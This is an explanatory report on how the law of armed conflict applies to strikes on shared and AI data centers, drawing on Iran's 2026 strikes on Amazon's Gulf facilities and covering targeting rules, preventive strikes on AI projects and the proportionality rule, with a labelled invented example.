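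Iranian organizations then widened the list of possible targets. On March 11 the Tasnim News Agency, which has close ties to the state, posted a list of dozens of facilities in the region under the label "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". The Intercept reports that it included Microsoft and Google data centers. The Revolutionary Guard later published its own list of about 18 companies. According to Particle.news' *Iran’s Revolutionary Guard Claims Strike on Amazon Cloud Site in Bahrain*, this list followed a deadline for attacks on American businesses. It included Apple, Meta, Intel and IBM, as well as Boeing and Tesla, which are not cloud companies.

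The Bridge Chronicle's *Amazon's Bahrain Data Centers Hit by Recent Iranian Military Strikes* also names Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco as companies under threat. Later damage to an Oracle site in Dubai is far less well documented than the damage to Amazon's buildings. Tom's Hardware reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard also threatened OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate data center in the UAE. Stargate comes closest to a strategic AI project of all the sites that Iran struck or threatened.

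### Iran's stated reasons

Iran gave different reasons at different times. After the March strikes, Iranian state media said the Guard had attacked the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. Just Security takes "identify" literally and questions how bombing a data center could reveal what it does. The Intercept paraphrases the aim as highlighting that role, which makes more sense as a public message. Haranas gives the Guard's reason as Amazon's support for the American military.

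In April the Guard called the Bahrain attack its first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms and said it was retaliating for assassinations of Iranians, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). The word "first" is odd because the Guard had already claimed the March strikes. The Guard said it struck in July because the United States had attacked a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, in southwestern Iran, the day before.

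Only the March explanation concerns what the data centers might have been used for. In the other two, Iran treats Amazon as an American company it could strike in retaliation for an American or Israeli attack. Iran's public reasons may not be its real ones, and its planners may have had intelligence that they kept secret. But Iran has published no evidence that any of these data centers were used for military work.

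### Whether the sites were commingled

Nobody outside the companies and governments involved knows whether the Gulf sites hosted military work. Amazon is one of the Pentagon's main cloud suppliers, and *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the American military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud. The military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. Amazon's cloud spans dozens of countries, so these facts do not show that the damaged buildings hosted American military work.

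According to Just Security, the Gulf sites probably did not hold the most sensitive American military work. The United States requires its cloud contractors to keep military data inside the country unless the data is on Defense Department premises or an official has authorized an exception, and the sites were not on American bases. But armed forces that use AI in fast-moving operations want computers nearby to reduce delay, so any military use of the sites was, in Just Security's assessment, more likely to involve running AI than storing data. The armed forces of the UAE, Bahrain or Israel might also have been customers, but no public information shows that they were.

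The strikes are therefore a poor test of commingling as protection. If the buildings held only civilian work, Iran had no military project to weigh against the harm to banks and delivery companies. If they also held military work, it is not known whether Iran knew about it. Whether the attacks were lawful depends on the same missing facts. At most, one can conclude that thousands of civilian customers did not deter Iran from attacking, and even that assumes its planners considered them.

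The evidence on civilian losses is more useful, because the outages would have been much the same with or without a military customer in the building. Losing two of its three zones disrupted services across a region, and most customers recovered by moving their workloads abroad. They had advantages that the customers of a strategic AI project might lack. Amazon had spare regions far from the fighting, and customers in Bahrain had three weeks to leave between the first and second failures. An attacker determined to stop an AI project might hit every zone on the first night.

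Iran's threats also show that keeping military work in separate buildings may not be enough to protect a company's civilian data centers. Amazon's Pentagon-only regions should make its ordinary data centers less useful as military targets, but the Guard's list named whole companies. If an enemy chooses targets by owner, a bank in Dubai can lose its records because its cloud provider has a Pentagon contract, even if all the work under that contract is done in the United States.

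## When a shared data center may lawfully be attacked

Under the law of armed conflict, every object is either a military objective, which an enemy may attack, or a civilian object, which it may not. A data center that serves both an army and a bank must still fall into one of these two categories. The common label "dual-use" has no legal effect.

### The two-part test

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

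Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a July 2026 primer, explains that an attacker must apply the test to each object separately. A bridge that carries tanks doesn't make a country's whole transport network a lawful target. Likewise, a data center that runs military software doesn't make all of its owner's buildings lawful targets, so the Revolutionary Guard's list of American companies could not serve as a list of lawful targets.

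The test for an effective contribution is fairly easy to meet. Military action includes supply and logistics as well as combat, and the object doesn't have to be indispensable. Lawyers disagree about how close the connection must be. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual says the contribution need not be direct or proximate, while a study group of the International Law Association asks for "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting". Just Security's analysis of the Gulf strikes quotes both and says the second condition will probably settle more cases.

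A definite advantage is one the attacker can identify in concrete terms, though it may take time to arrive. It must also be military, so frightening the public, hurting a company's share price or pushing a government toward peace talks does not count.

This condition is harder to apply when data is backed up elsewhere. Suppose an army keeps the same satellite images in three data centers. According to Just Security, destroying one of them would still offer a definite but small advantage. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that the advantage might be too small to make the building a lawful target. UNIDIR argues instead that an attacker should assess the advantage as if the backups did not exist. Alcala and Nasu's reading fits the treaty's wording better, because the treaty refers to the circumstances at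 the time, and these include the other two copies. But their reading would also let an army protect all three sites just by copying its files, unless the enemy planned to attack all three together.

### Nature, location, use and purpose

An object qualifies as a military objective by *nature* if it is inherently military, like a warplane, and it remains one even when idle. A commercial data center is not inherently military. It could qualify by *location* if it stood inside a military base, but most shared data centers don't. Whether they qualify nearly always depends on their present use or intended future use.

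*Use* refers to the object's current function. The proportion of military use is irrelevant, so a data center can meet the first condition whether the army uses one server in a hundred or ninety. When the army leaves, the building becomes civilian again, unless there is good reason to expect the army to return.

*Purpose* means intended future use. The law includes it so that a commander who knows the enemy is about to use a building for military ends need not wait until it does. Because almost anything could someday help an army, the primer requires that a reasonable commander be able to conclude from reliable information that the enemy will use the object for military ends. Worst-case assumptions and the mere possibility of converting the object are not enough.

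The primer illustrates the difference with two warehouses belonging to Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. According to reports from July 2026, Ukrainian drones struck them and killed eight workers. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the warehouses supplied parts for drones. If they regularly passed such parts to the Russian military, they were targets by use. If they only stocked ordinary electronics that the military had not bought or otherwise secured, they remained civilian, even though someone could have built drones from the stock.

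Alcala and Nasu read purpose more broadly. They argue that states have long treated oil refineries and some other civilian infrastructure as targets because of their design or latent military potential. On their reading, a data center may qualify as a target before any armed force uses it. A contract for military use of its equipment, or military ownership of the machines, could be enough to show the enemy's intent. They suggest that even privately owned computers might qualify if they were powerful enough to run battlefield simulations in real time.

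### Four data centers

The following examples assume that a war is under way and that the attacker knows what each building does.

A data center that runs targeting software is the easiest to classify as a military objective. Its present use contributes to the fighting, and destroying it would probably slow the enemy's attacks. The attacker's main difficulty is knowing whether the software is still there, since the enemy might move it to another region in less time than it takes to plan an airstrike.

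Military personnel files are harder to classify. Just Security's closest example is a data center that stores records on civilian government employees with no military role, such as park rangers who work for the US Army Corps of Engineers. It concludes that such a site makes no effective contribution to military action. For soldiers' records, the answer may depend on what the records are used for. A database that shows which reservists can fly helicopters, and where to send their call-up orders, helps an army mobilize, but the pension records of retired soldiers do not. Payroll records fall in between. Soldiers who miss a month's pay will usually keep fighting, so the military advantage of destroying the records may be too uncertain to justify an attack.

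A data center that trained a military model last year but has since returned to commercial work is a civilian object. According to Just Security, past training is not enough to make the site a lawful target, and it must have a current or planned military use. Destroying the building would also not deprive the army of the finished model, which it already has on other machines. The data center would lose its civilian status if the army planned to return and retrain the model on new battlefield data.

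The last data center is training a frontier model and has no military customer yet. It is the hard case for MAIM, because a rival would want to strike before the model had an obvious military use.

### Whether feared future power counts as purpose

A state that wanted to bomb the fourth data center would have to argue that the site was a target by purpose. Under the primer's standard, it would need evidence of how the other side intended to use the site, and its own fear, however sincere, would not count. Opinio Juris suggests that an explicit contract to host future military AI might suffice. A secret plan to give the model to the armed forces after training would also be strong evidence, but a speech about how AI will transform warfare would not be.

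The model resembles the uncommitted electronics in the warehouse, because it might be used to write advertisements or to plan airstrikes, and nobody has yet decided which. If the army had ordered the model, the site would be closer to an arms factory, which states generally accept as a target even before its weapons reach the front.

Alcala and Nasu's reading is more permissive. Frontier training sites contain some of the most powerful computers in the world, and a government might take them over in wartime. But Alcala and Nasu warn against presuming that any data center is a target, and they say that even a very valuable computer may not be a lawful target if the enemy has plenty of substitutes. They are also concerned with what existing machines could do in a war, whereas MAIM is about the power a state might gain from a model that doesn't exist yet.

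An attacker would still have to show that the strike offers a definite military advantage. That is difficult because the training run could fail, the model could turn out little better than the last one, and even a successful model might not bring military dominance. The Pentagon manual allows for delayed advantages, but that doesn't help an attacker who can't show that there will be any advantage.

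Under the prevailing reading of the law, fear of what a model might become does not make its data center a lawful target. An attacker has a much stronger case if it finds a plan for military use. Such plans may be easy to find, because several leading AI developers already sell to defense customers, but a contract with the company is not enough. According to Just Security, the object attacked must itself serve the military or be certain to do so. The attacker therefore has to link the contract to that particular data center.

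### The other tenants

The prevailing view is that a whole building becomes a military objective when an army uses part of it. A bank's servers two floors above the army's then lose their protection from attack, even if the bank has never dealt with the army and doesn't know it is there.

The rule treats each physical structure separately. On a campus with four buildings, military work in one leaves the other three civilian, even if they share a name and an owner. A minority of experts would also divide a single building, a position the primer shares. If the attacker could identify the military section and strike it alone, the rest of the building would stay civilian. That may work for a missile aimed at one wing of a warehouse, but it offers little protection to tenants of a data center, where fire and smoke spread and a customer's work may move from one server to another.

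Opinio Juris argues that bombing a mixed data center may be indiscriminate even if armed forces are using it, because a bomb can't hit only their servers. It cites the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, which disapproves of a cyberattack on an entire data center when a narrower one could reach the military servers alone. The argument is hard to reconcile with the view that the whole building is the military objective, because a bomb that hits the building has then hit a lawful target. The number of civilian customers matters more when the attacker weighs civilian harm, though states disagree about whether to count the civilian servers inside.

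Even if a shared data center becomes a lawful target, the technicians and cleaners inside remain civilians, so the attacker must take the risk to them into account. Apartment blocks across the road also remain civilian objects. Civilian property can therefore lose legal protection by sharing a building with a strategic AI project, but not merely by being in the same neighborhood, although a bomb may endanger both places.

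### American strikes in Iraq and Syria

*The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* (2025), the largest study of attacks on dual-use objects, covers the American-led air campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS) from 2014 to 2018. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin used text-analysis software and hand coding to extract 32,376 targets from 9,611 entries in the coalition's press releases. They sorted the targets into one purely military category and 14 dual-use categories, including homes, oil facilities, and media and telecom sites.

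They then compared the press releases with more detailed evidence, including more than 1,300 military assessments of possible civilian casualties, which Khan, an investigative reporter, had obtained by suing the Defense Department. The evidence also included more than 190 videos of strikes, and reporting and interviews in the places the coalition bombed.

Military personnel, equipment and facilities were the most common targets. Vehicles were the most common dual-use targets in both Mosul and Raqqa, the main ISIS cities, followed by transportation infrastructure. This included all five of Mosul's major bridges, which airstrikes destroyed to try to cut off ISIS's supplies.

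The press releases often omitted a target's civilian uses. None listed a school or a medical facility as a target, but ground reporting found that strikes had hit both. In December 2015 the coalition released a video of a strike on what it called a car-bomb factory, a building inside the main water-treatment plant in the Iraqi town of Qayyarah. ISIS had stored explosives at the plant, but the plant was still treating water for residents. The coalition at first denied hitting the site. When confronted with its own videos, it admitted that it had logged only one location for a group of strikes.

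Hathaway and colleagues expect their numbers to understate attacks on dual-use objects, because the press releases usually described a target by its military function. The numbers don't show how many strikes were illegal, since the study assumes that the coalition judged every intended target lawful. The article also suggests that the term "dual-use" has made armed forces more willing to attack such objects, but data from a single campaign can't show whether it has.

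None of the 14 categories covers data centers, but the coalition's mistakes suggest how attacks on them could go wrong. Analysts who watched from the air missed civilian uses that local people could have pointed out. From the outside, a data center that holds hospital records looks much like one that holds military intelligence.

The article mainly recommends that armed forces find out what civilians use an object for before attacking it, using satellite data, household surveys and local reporting, and that they track the longer-term harm afterward. It also recommends that states give civilian losses more weight in targeting decisions and stop attacking objects solely because they help pay for a war. Khan took no part in these recommendations, to stay within the limits of a journalist's role.

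Nobody appears to have published a direct reply. Alcala and Nasu come closest to an opposing view. They also find the term "dual-use" misleading, but they argue that continued civilian use does not keep an object from being a target. They see attacks on refineries and similar infrastructure as long-established practice, whereas Hathaway and colleagues see a dangerous expansion since the 1991 Gulf War. Long-established practice doesn't prove that such attacks are lawful, because the modern treaties were meant to forbid some of what armies used to do.

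### Objects that help pay for a war

The United States holds that an object can contribute effectively to military action by sustaining the enemy's ability to fight, including by earning the enemy money. Exported oil is the usual example. Defenders of this view also cite the American Civil War, when the Union destroyed raw cotton because the Confederacy exported it to pay for weapons. British, French and Russian leaders have justified strikes on ISIS oil facilities on similar grounds.

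Most states and experts reject the American position. The expert groups that drafted manuals on war at sea, in the air and in cyberspace all decided against it, and New Zealand dropped a similar passage from its manual in 2017. When the United States pressed NATO countries to attack Afghan poppy production because drug profits were funding the insurgency, several objected.

Critics argue that the American view has no natural limit, since every business that pays taxes helps its government fight. Supporters reply that the attacker must still show a definite military advantage, which would rule out attacks on sources of income that the enemy could easily replace or that the attacker couldn't confidently trace to military action. This requirement narrows the rule, but the attacker must still predict how an enemy government would adjust its budget, which is much harder than predicting the effect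 of destroying a fuel depot.

An AI data center with no military customers could earn a great deal from business subscriptions. Under the American view, an enemy might argue that this income sustained the war. Because American companies own most of the world's hyperscale capacity, the United States could suffer badly if its enemies adopted this view.

### When the attacker is unsure

Real attackers usually know less than those in the four examples. The prevailing view is that an attacker must treat an object as civilian when in doubt about its status. The Pentagon's manual likewise requires commanders to presume objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

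The law allows an attacker some doubt. According to Just Security, how much depends on how valuable the target is, how likely the attack is to succeed, and how many civilians would suffer if the attacker was wrong. An attack launched with too little certainty is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

This presumption should protect many cloud buildings, because an enemy may know only which region an army uses. If the region has six data centers and the army uses one, bombing all six would mean attacking five civilian objects.

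Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicize the civilian nature of their facilities and to consider tagging military work to distinguish it from civilian work. A company with military customers may hesitate to identify its civilian buildings, because an enemy could then find the military ones by elimination. But secrecy makes it easier for a careless enemy to mistake a hospital's data center for a military one.

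### Legal verdicts on the Gulf strikes

Two legal analyses from March 2026 reach different conclusions about Iran's first strikes on Amazon's data centers. The one in Opinio Juris calls the strikes "likely war crimes" and finds no sign that the sites were supporting military AI or were going to. The one in Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use and were almost certainly not going to have one, but that too little is publicly known for a definitive judgment.

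Iran's explanation in March weakens its case. If it struck the sites to find out what they were used for, it ignored the rule that an attacker must determine a site's use before striking it. Hickey and colleagues report a more specific claim, that the American military used the sites to host systems for intelligence analysis and war simulations. If that were true, the sites could well have been military objectives, but Iran has published no evidence for it.

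A war-crime finding also depends on what the attackers knew and intended. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* describes International Criminal Court rulings that make such a finding somewhat easier. Under these rulings, an attack on civilians can be a war crime even if it was also aimed at a military objective, and harming civilians need not have been its main purpose. A prosecutor would still need evidence that Iran directed the attack at civilians, and nobody outside Iran has published the intelligence or orders behind it.

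Just Security's caution is therefore better supported on the question of criminal guilt. Opinio Juris also treats similar gaps in the evidence differently. It declines to judge the American and Israeli strikes on data centers in Tehran because too little is known, though it says they also risk being unlawful. But the public record supports Opinio Juris on the narrower question of whether Iran has justified its strikes.

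Iran later called some of its attacks retaliation, but retaliation doesn't turn a civilian building into a military objective. Customary law may still allow *reprisals* against civilian objects in narrow circumstances. Reprisals are otherwise illegal acts meant to make an enemy stop its own violations. A state must first demand that the violations stop, give a warning and try other means. According to Just Security's primer, a state may direct reprisals only at the state responsible, so Iran could not attack Kuwait in reprisal for American violations. The same reasoning applies to data centers in Bahrain.

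### Strikes in peacetime

A state that bombed a rival's AI project in peacetime would also have to satisfy the UN Charter's rules on going to war, most likely by claiming self-defense. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* describes self-defense as a response to an actual or imminent armed attack. Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and it would be hard to show that one was imminent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the sabotage under MAIM as "preventive", a word lawyers often use for action against a threat that is not yet imminent.

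Robert Kolb, a law professor at the University of Geneva, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello Targeting* (2026) that self-defense restricts the choice of targets most when the fighting is limited. The defending state must then aim at something connected with the attack it wants to stop. After a full-scale invasion, the victim can usually strike military objectives anywhere in the invader's territory. The same data center could therefore be a permissible target during a major war but not for a single strike in peacetime.

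Kolb's main example is a 2003 International Court of Justice judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, which followed attacks on two ships. The court was not satisfied that the American attacks were necessary. It noted that the United States had complained to Iran about minelaying and attacks on shipping, but found no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms. A state that bombed an AI project without first objecting to it would face a similar problem. Public warnings like those MAIM relies on might help, but they would not make a training run an armed attack.

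Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, is a closer precedent because Israel feared what the reactor would later make possible. The UN Security Council condemned the strike.

Some people who want to prevent superintelligence have proposed a treaty that would permit military strikes. *Article XII*, a draft treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, says that self-defense may require preemptive action and authorizes it against members and non-members. The notes to a similar draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would keep narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy had failed, followed by a review to guard against abuse. States that joined could consent in advance to strikes on their territory. But a treaty can't take away the rights of a state that never joined it, so an attack on that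 state's data centers would still have to satisfy the UN Charter.

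## How the proportionality rule counts civilian harm

Even if an attacker can show that a data center is a military objective, the *proportionality* rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Homes and civilian customers can make a strike on a strategic AI project unlawful mainly through this rule, so the legal protection they give a defender depends largely on which harms the rule counts.

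### Harm on one side, advantage on the other

Additional Protocol I contains the rule. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, conclude from state practice that it is also customary law, so it binds the United States, Israel and Iran, which have not ratified the Protocol. The rule weighs civilian deaths, civilian injuries and damage to civilian objects against a "concrete and direct" military advantage.

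Indirect harm can count too. Delegates at the conference that negotiated the treaty rejected attempts to count only losses close to the target, according to *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Laurent Gisel's report on a 2016 meeting of about 20 experts in Quebec. Gisel was then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The death of a patient in a hospital 50 miles away can therefore count if it happens because a data center burned down. The military benefit weighed against such harm can't be vague or remote.

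This wording is a problem for a state that wants to stop a rival's AI project early. Hathaway and colleagues quote a 2003 ICRC report, according to which the advantage should be substantial and relatively immediate, and gains that would appear only in the long term should be disregarded. Shutting down software that is currently choosing targets would meet this standard, but halting a training run that might yield a decisive weapon in three years probably would not. American lawyers might be more lenient, since the definition of a military objective in the Pentagon's manual includes delayed advantages.

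Both sides of the comparison are forecasts. JUSTICE (2026), the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, describes the test as "conduct-oriented, not result-oriented". A commander has not broken the rule if a missile kills 50 civilians by setting off a chemical store next to the target that the commander had no way of learning about. Launching an attack that is expected to kill 50 civilians for a trivial military gain does break the rule, even if nobody was there when it hit.

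### No agreed measure of "excessive"

No general quota can fix how many civilian deaths an attacker may accept in order to kill a mid-level commander, according to JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025), although some military manuals set maximum ratios. In an Israeli manual that Gisel quotes, the matter is "a question of degree". The lawyers who reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for a war-crimes prosecutor saw a deeper difficulty in comparing lives with military advantage, which are "unlike quantities and values" with no common unit.

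Lawyers also disagree about close cases. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty advises that when there is reason to hesitate, the interests of civilians should prevail. JINSA, a Washington think tank that promotes American military cooperation with Israel, argues in *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality* that harm slightly greater than the gain does not break the rule, because "excessive" suggests a much larger imbalance. That is a fair reading of the word, but civilian harm and military gain have no common unit, so nobody can tell a slight imbalance from a large one.

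A criminal conviction under the statute of the International Criminal Court requires more than a breach of the proportionality rule. The attacker must have known that the harm would be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage.

### Two ways to count a shared building

When an army uses part of a building, the whole building usually becomes a military objective. Governments and the ICRC disagree about whether damage to the civilian part still counts as civilian harm under the proportionality rule.

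In the American and Israeli view, a data center that has become a military objective is no longer a civilian object, so its destruction doesn't count as civilian damage. A commander can ignore the loss of a bank's servers inside it and doesn't have to look for ways to spare them. Harm to civilians inside and to the buildings around it still counts. According to Just Security, this view applies at least to objects that an attacker can't hit in part without damaging the rest, which describes most data centers under missile attack. Opinions differ about larger areas, such as a military base with civilian buildings on it.

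In the Red Cross view, which also has wide support, the attacker must count damage to the civilian parts and take feasible steps to reduce it. Hathaway and colleagues favor this approach. If fighters store weapons in one apartment of a building, they argue, the other apartments are still people's homes, so their loss should count. Otherwise, critics say, a commander could ignore all of a building's civilian uses because of a minimal military one.

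An Israeli strike on the Jabalya refugee camp in Gaza destroyed an entire residential block to kill a senior Hamas figure in the tunnels below. An Israeli military spokesman called the civilian deaths regrettable and the target legitimate. Both views of the proportionality rule required the attackers to weigh the residents' lives, but only the Red Cross view would also have required them to weigh the loss of the homes directly above the target.

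There is a straightforward textual argument for the American and Israeli view, since the treaty counts damage to "civilian objects" and has no category for partly civilian ones. But the treaty doesn't require an object to be a whole building. A rack of servers used only by a bank could also be an object, and destroying it would then count as civilian damage even on a strict reading.

### An invented example

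This example and its numbers are invented. A data center stands at the edge of a city. Twelve people work there at night, and 80 people live close enough for blast or debris to reach them. Of the center's 10,000 servers, 500 run targeting software for the army, and the rest serve civilians. One customer is a hospital. If an attack knocked out the data center, the hospital's patient-record system would be down for six hours before staff could restart it elsewhere.

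The attacker's planners expect a night strike to destroy the building and kill four of the staff. They also expect it to kill five neighbors, injure 20 more and damage 15 homes. A doctor advising them thinks one patient would die because the outage would delay treatment.

Suppose the same data center, with the same staff and customers, stood in a desert with no neighbors. The table shows what the planners would have to count in each place.

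| Expected harm | City: American and Israeli view | City: Red Cross view | Desert: American and Israeli view | Desert: Red Cross view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff killed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Neighbors killed | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Patients killed by the outage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbors injured | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Homes damaged | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian servers destroyed | Not counted | 9,500 | Not counted | 9,500 |

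Moving to the desert cuts the expected deaths from ten to five, whichever view the attacker takes. The move doesn't change how the servers count, because they count equally in both places under the Red Cross view and in neither under the American and Israeli view.

A defender would therefore get more legal protection for its project from people living nearby than from companies renting machines inside. Tenants add to the civilian harm counted under both views only if losing their services would kill or injure someone, or damage other civilian property. If the desert site ran without staff and the hospital had an instant backup, an attacker who held the American and Israeli view would have no civilian harm to weigh.

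The figure of 9,500 also depends on how the cloud company arranges its machines. According to Just Security, the Red Cross view covers servers that the attacker can identify as solely civilian. If the army's work runs on 500 separate machines, the view covers the other 9,500. But if the cloud company uses virtual machines to spread that work across all 10,000 servers, an attacker might not be able to identify any server as solely civilian. The other customers' equipment would then count for much less in the proportionality assessment, even though the amount of military computing is the same.

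Even under the Red Cross view, there is no formula for weighing servers against lives. A commander who thought ten deaths acceptable might decide that the added loss of 9,500 civilian servers made the total harm excessive, or might regard the servers as replaceable property that hardly changed the decision.

### Outages, lost income and inconvenience

The patient's death in the example is an indirect effect of the strike. Gillard (2018), in a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, explains that a commander has to ask whether the attack would cause the harm and whether it is reasonable to expect it. Under British military doctrine, for example, planners who expect burning fuel from a bombed depot to flow into a residential area must count the people it would injure there.

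The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* (2024) takes the broad position that an attacker must count all reasonably foreseeable indirect harm to civilians, including harm that follows when a target stops working. The main objection is that this harm depends too much on things outside the attacker's control, such as how fast the enemy makes repairs. Gisel describes a proposal to generally count effects over days and weeks but not over months and years. The hospital's six-hour outage would fall well within that limit, but illnesses that doctors missed two years later for lack of old records would not.

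Lawyers agree that inconvenience alone doesn't count as civilian harm. According to Just Security, people in Dubai losing access to their bank accounts after the March 2026 strikes would count only if the outage eventually led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Most of the disruption the press reported from the Gulf, including failed payment and food-delivery apps, would therefore have had little legal weight even if the data centers had been military objectives.

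Lawyers have not settled whether a civilian system that stops working counts as damage if nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. The ICRC counts loss of function as damage, so it would give some weight to an outage that made hospital staff switch to paper for six hours, even if every patient was fine. A stricter lawyer would consider the outage only an inconvenience to staff.

Most of the experts in Quebec thought that economic losses mattered if they came from the destruction of a particular object, so a working market stall should weigh more than an abandoned garage. Some would leave out future earnings, because commanders lack the expertise to estimate them. The Pentagon's manual also excludes jobs lost when an attacker destroys a tank factory. Under the Red Cross view, then, a server that handles a shop's orders could weigh more than an idle one, but the customers the shop loses next year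 might not count.

Some civilian services have protection beyond the proportionality rule. Luke Moffett and Alannah Travers, writing in Opinio Juris, point to a separate rule against destroying or disabling objects that civilians need to survive. Lawyers have traditionally applied it to objects such as food, livestock and drinking water. Moffett and Travers suggest that it might also cover a data center whose software runs a city's water supply. This makes sense if the pumps can't work without the software, but the argument is weaker if engineers can run them by hand.

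### Harm the attacker can't see

An attacker has to count only foreseeable harm, and outsiders seldom know which services run in a particular cloud data center. Buzatu adds that providers can reroute work between sites as demand changes, so even a correct list of tenants might soon be out of date.

The ICRC replies that an attacker must do everything feasible to find out how a strike would affect civilians. Before striking infrastructure that an army shares with civilians, planners should map the likely effects on essential services as carefully as the effects on the enemy, even when this is difficult. But if planners make a serious effort and still don't learn that a hospital depends on the building, they will not count harm to the hospital's patients, and the attack may be lawful even though patients die.

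Attackers may discount hidden victims even further for psychological reasons. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch ran five experiments in which 2,204 participants considered whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy target if the strike would also kill a bystander. Few approved when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many approved when they didn't know who the bystander was. These participants were more permissive than the law, which requires attackers to presume that an unidentified person is a civilian. People who depend on a cloud service are even more anonymous, and an officer looking at a photograph of a windowless building may easily forget them.

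### Whether data is an object

The treaty protects civilian objects, and lawyers disagree about whether data is one. If it is, wiping a bank's records damages a civilian object even when every machine still works. If it isn't, only the consequences of the loss count, such as a patient receiving the wrong drug because a hospital has lost its allergy records.

Under the Red Cross view, the dispute matters less when a bomb destroys the disks, because the attacker may have to count the equipment anyway. But the equipment is a poor measure of what customers lose. A disk that costs a few hundred dollars might hold the only copy of a country's land registry. After the attacks on Bahrain, Amazon could buy new servers but could not recover data that customers had stored only there.

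Treating data as an object would strengthen the legal position of civilian tenants, but an attacker would still need some way to know what the tenants had stored and whether they had other copies.

### How backups change both sides

A backup reduces the harm of a strike if it belongs to civilians and reduces the military advantage if it belongs to the army. In the invented example, if the hospital keeps a live copy of its system in another region and can switch to it within a minute, the strike is no longer expected to cause the patient's death and becomes easier to justify. If only the army has such a copy, the attacker would kill ten civilians to interrupt the targeting software for a minute, which would be much harder to justify.

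If the attacker plans to hit every copy at once, the military advantage grows, but so does the civilian harm, because planners must count the staff and neighbors at every site.

A frontier AI developer can back up a finished model, but not the scarce chips that train the next one. If it lost those chips and had no spare cluster, it would have to stop or slow its work. Backup copies therefore give less legal protection to a large training site than to a military archive, at least if the attacker can show that the training has concrete military value.

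Backups also run out, as they did for Amazon's customers in the UAE when a second zone failed. A commander planning a second strike might therefore have to expect far more civilian harm than from the first, even if the two buildings were identical.

Hathaway and colleagues want states to also consider *cumulative harm*, the damage that builds up over many attacks. They believe this is already the best reading of the law but acknowledge that influential states disagree. The argument is strong for a cloud region, because each building's importance to civilians depends on how many others are still working.

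### Choosing a less harmful attack

An attacker must take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least reduce civilian harm, even if the expected harm would not be excessive. In the invented example, a commander might reasonably decide that striking the targeting software was worth ten civilian deaths. The strike would still be unlawful if another feasible method would bring the same advantage and kill nobody.

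One alternative is a cyber operation that cuts off the army's access to its data or disables its servers. Another is to strike only the part of the building that holds the military machines, if the attacker knows where they are and has a precise enough weapon. According to Just Security, under the Red Cross view an attacker would have to consider such methods to spare the civilian servers. Under the American and Israeli view, a commander would not have to consider them for that reason, but would still have to consider a cyber operation if it could save the night staff and the neighbors.

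The ICRC points out that cyberattacks have to pass the proportionality test too. If the code could spread from the army's machines to the provider's other customers, it might shut down more hospitals than a missile would. A cyberattack also has to be feasible. If a state made its AI project almost impossible to hack, the attacker's lawyers could argue that a missile was the least harmful method left.

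The timing of an attack can also reduce harm, although it may only move the risk to other people. At night the data center in the example has 12 workers inside and the neighbors are asleep at home. By day 60 workers might be inside while most of the neighbors are out, so the planners would have to work out which time would endanger fewer people.

The attacker could also warn people to leave. The experts in Quebec discussed a house whose residents would survive if warned but would lose their home. Some thought their displacement should count as civilian harm. Others would count it only if it was likely to cause death or injury, for instance in freezing weather. A warning might defeat an attack on military data, because the army could copy the files elsewhere within hours. But nobody can remove hundreds of thousands of chips from a training site in an evening, so an attacker who wanted to destroy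 them could give the neighbors time to get out. The protection their presence gave the site would then largely disappear.

An attacker can also choose weapons that do less damage. During its 1999 campaign in Serbia, NATO used bombs that scattered carbon fibers to short-circuit the power grid. The bombs were designed to disable the grid temporarily, not destroy it, to preserve its civilian functions.

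### How experts judged the same attacks

The lack of a formula might not matter much if trained people usually agreed about what was excessive. In *Unreliable Protection*, a 2020 article in the European Journal of International Law, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues tested whether they do.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes a survey of 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 ordinary American citizens. Participants considered two wartime scenarios and judged how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each. The researchers then checked whether people with the same expertise gave similar answers, whether the answers changed when relevant facts changed, and how well participants resisted bias.

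The academic experts and officers understood the principle, and their answers responded to the relevant facts more reliably than ordinary citizens' answers did. But neither group reached reasonable agreement on how much harm was acceptable. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said they had hoped experts would help them value military advantage in terms of civilian lives, and concluded, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be."

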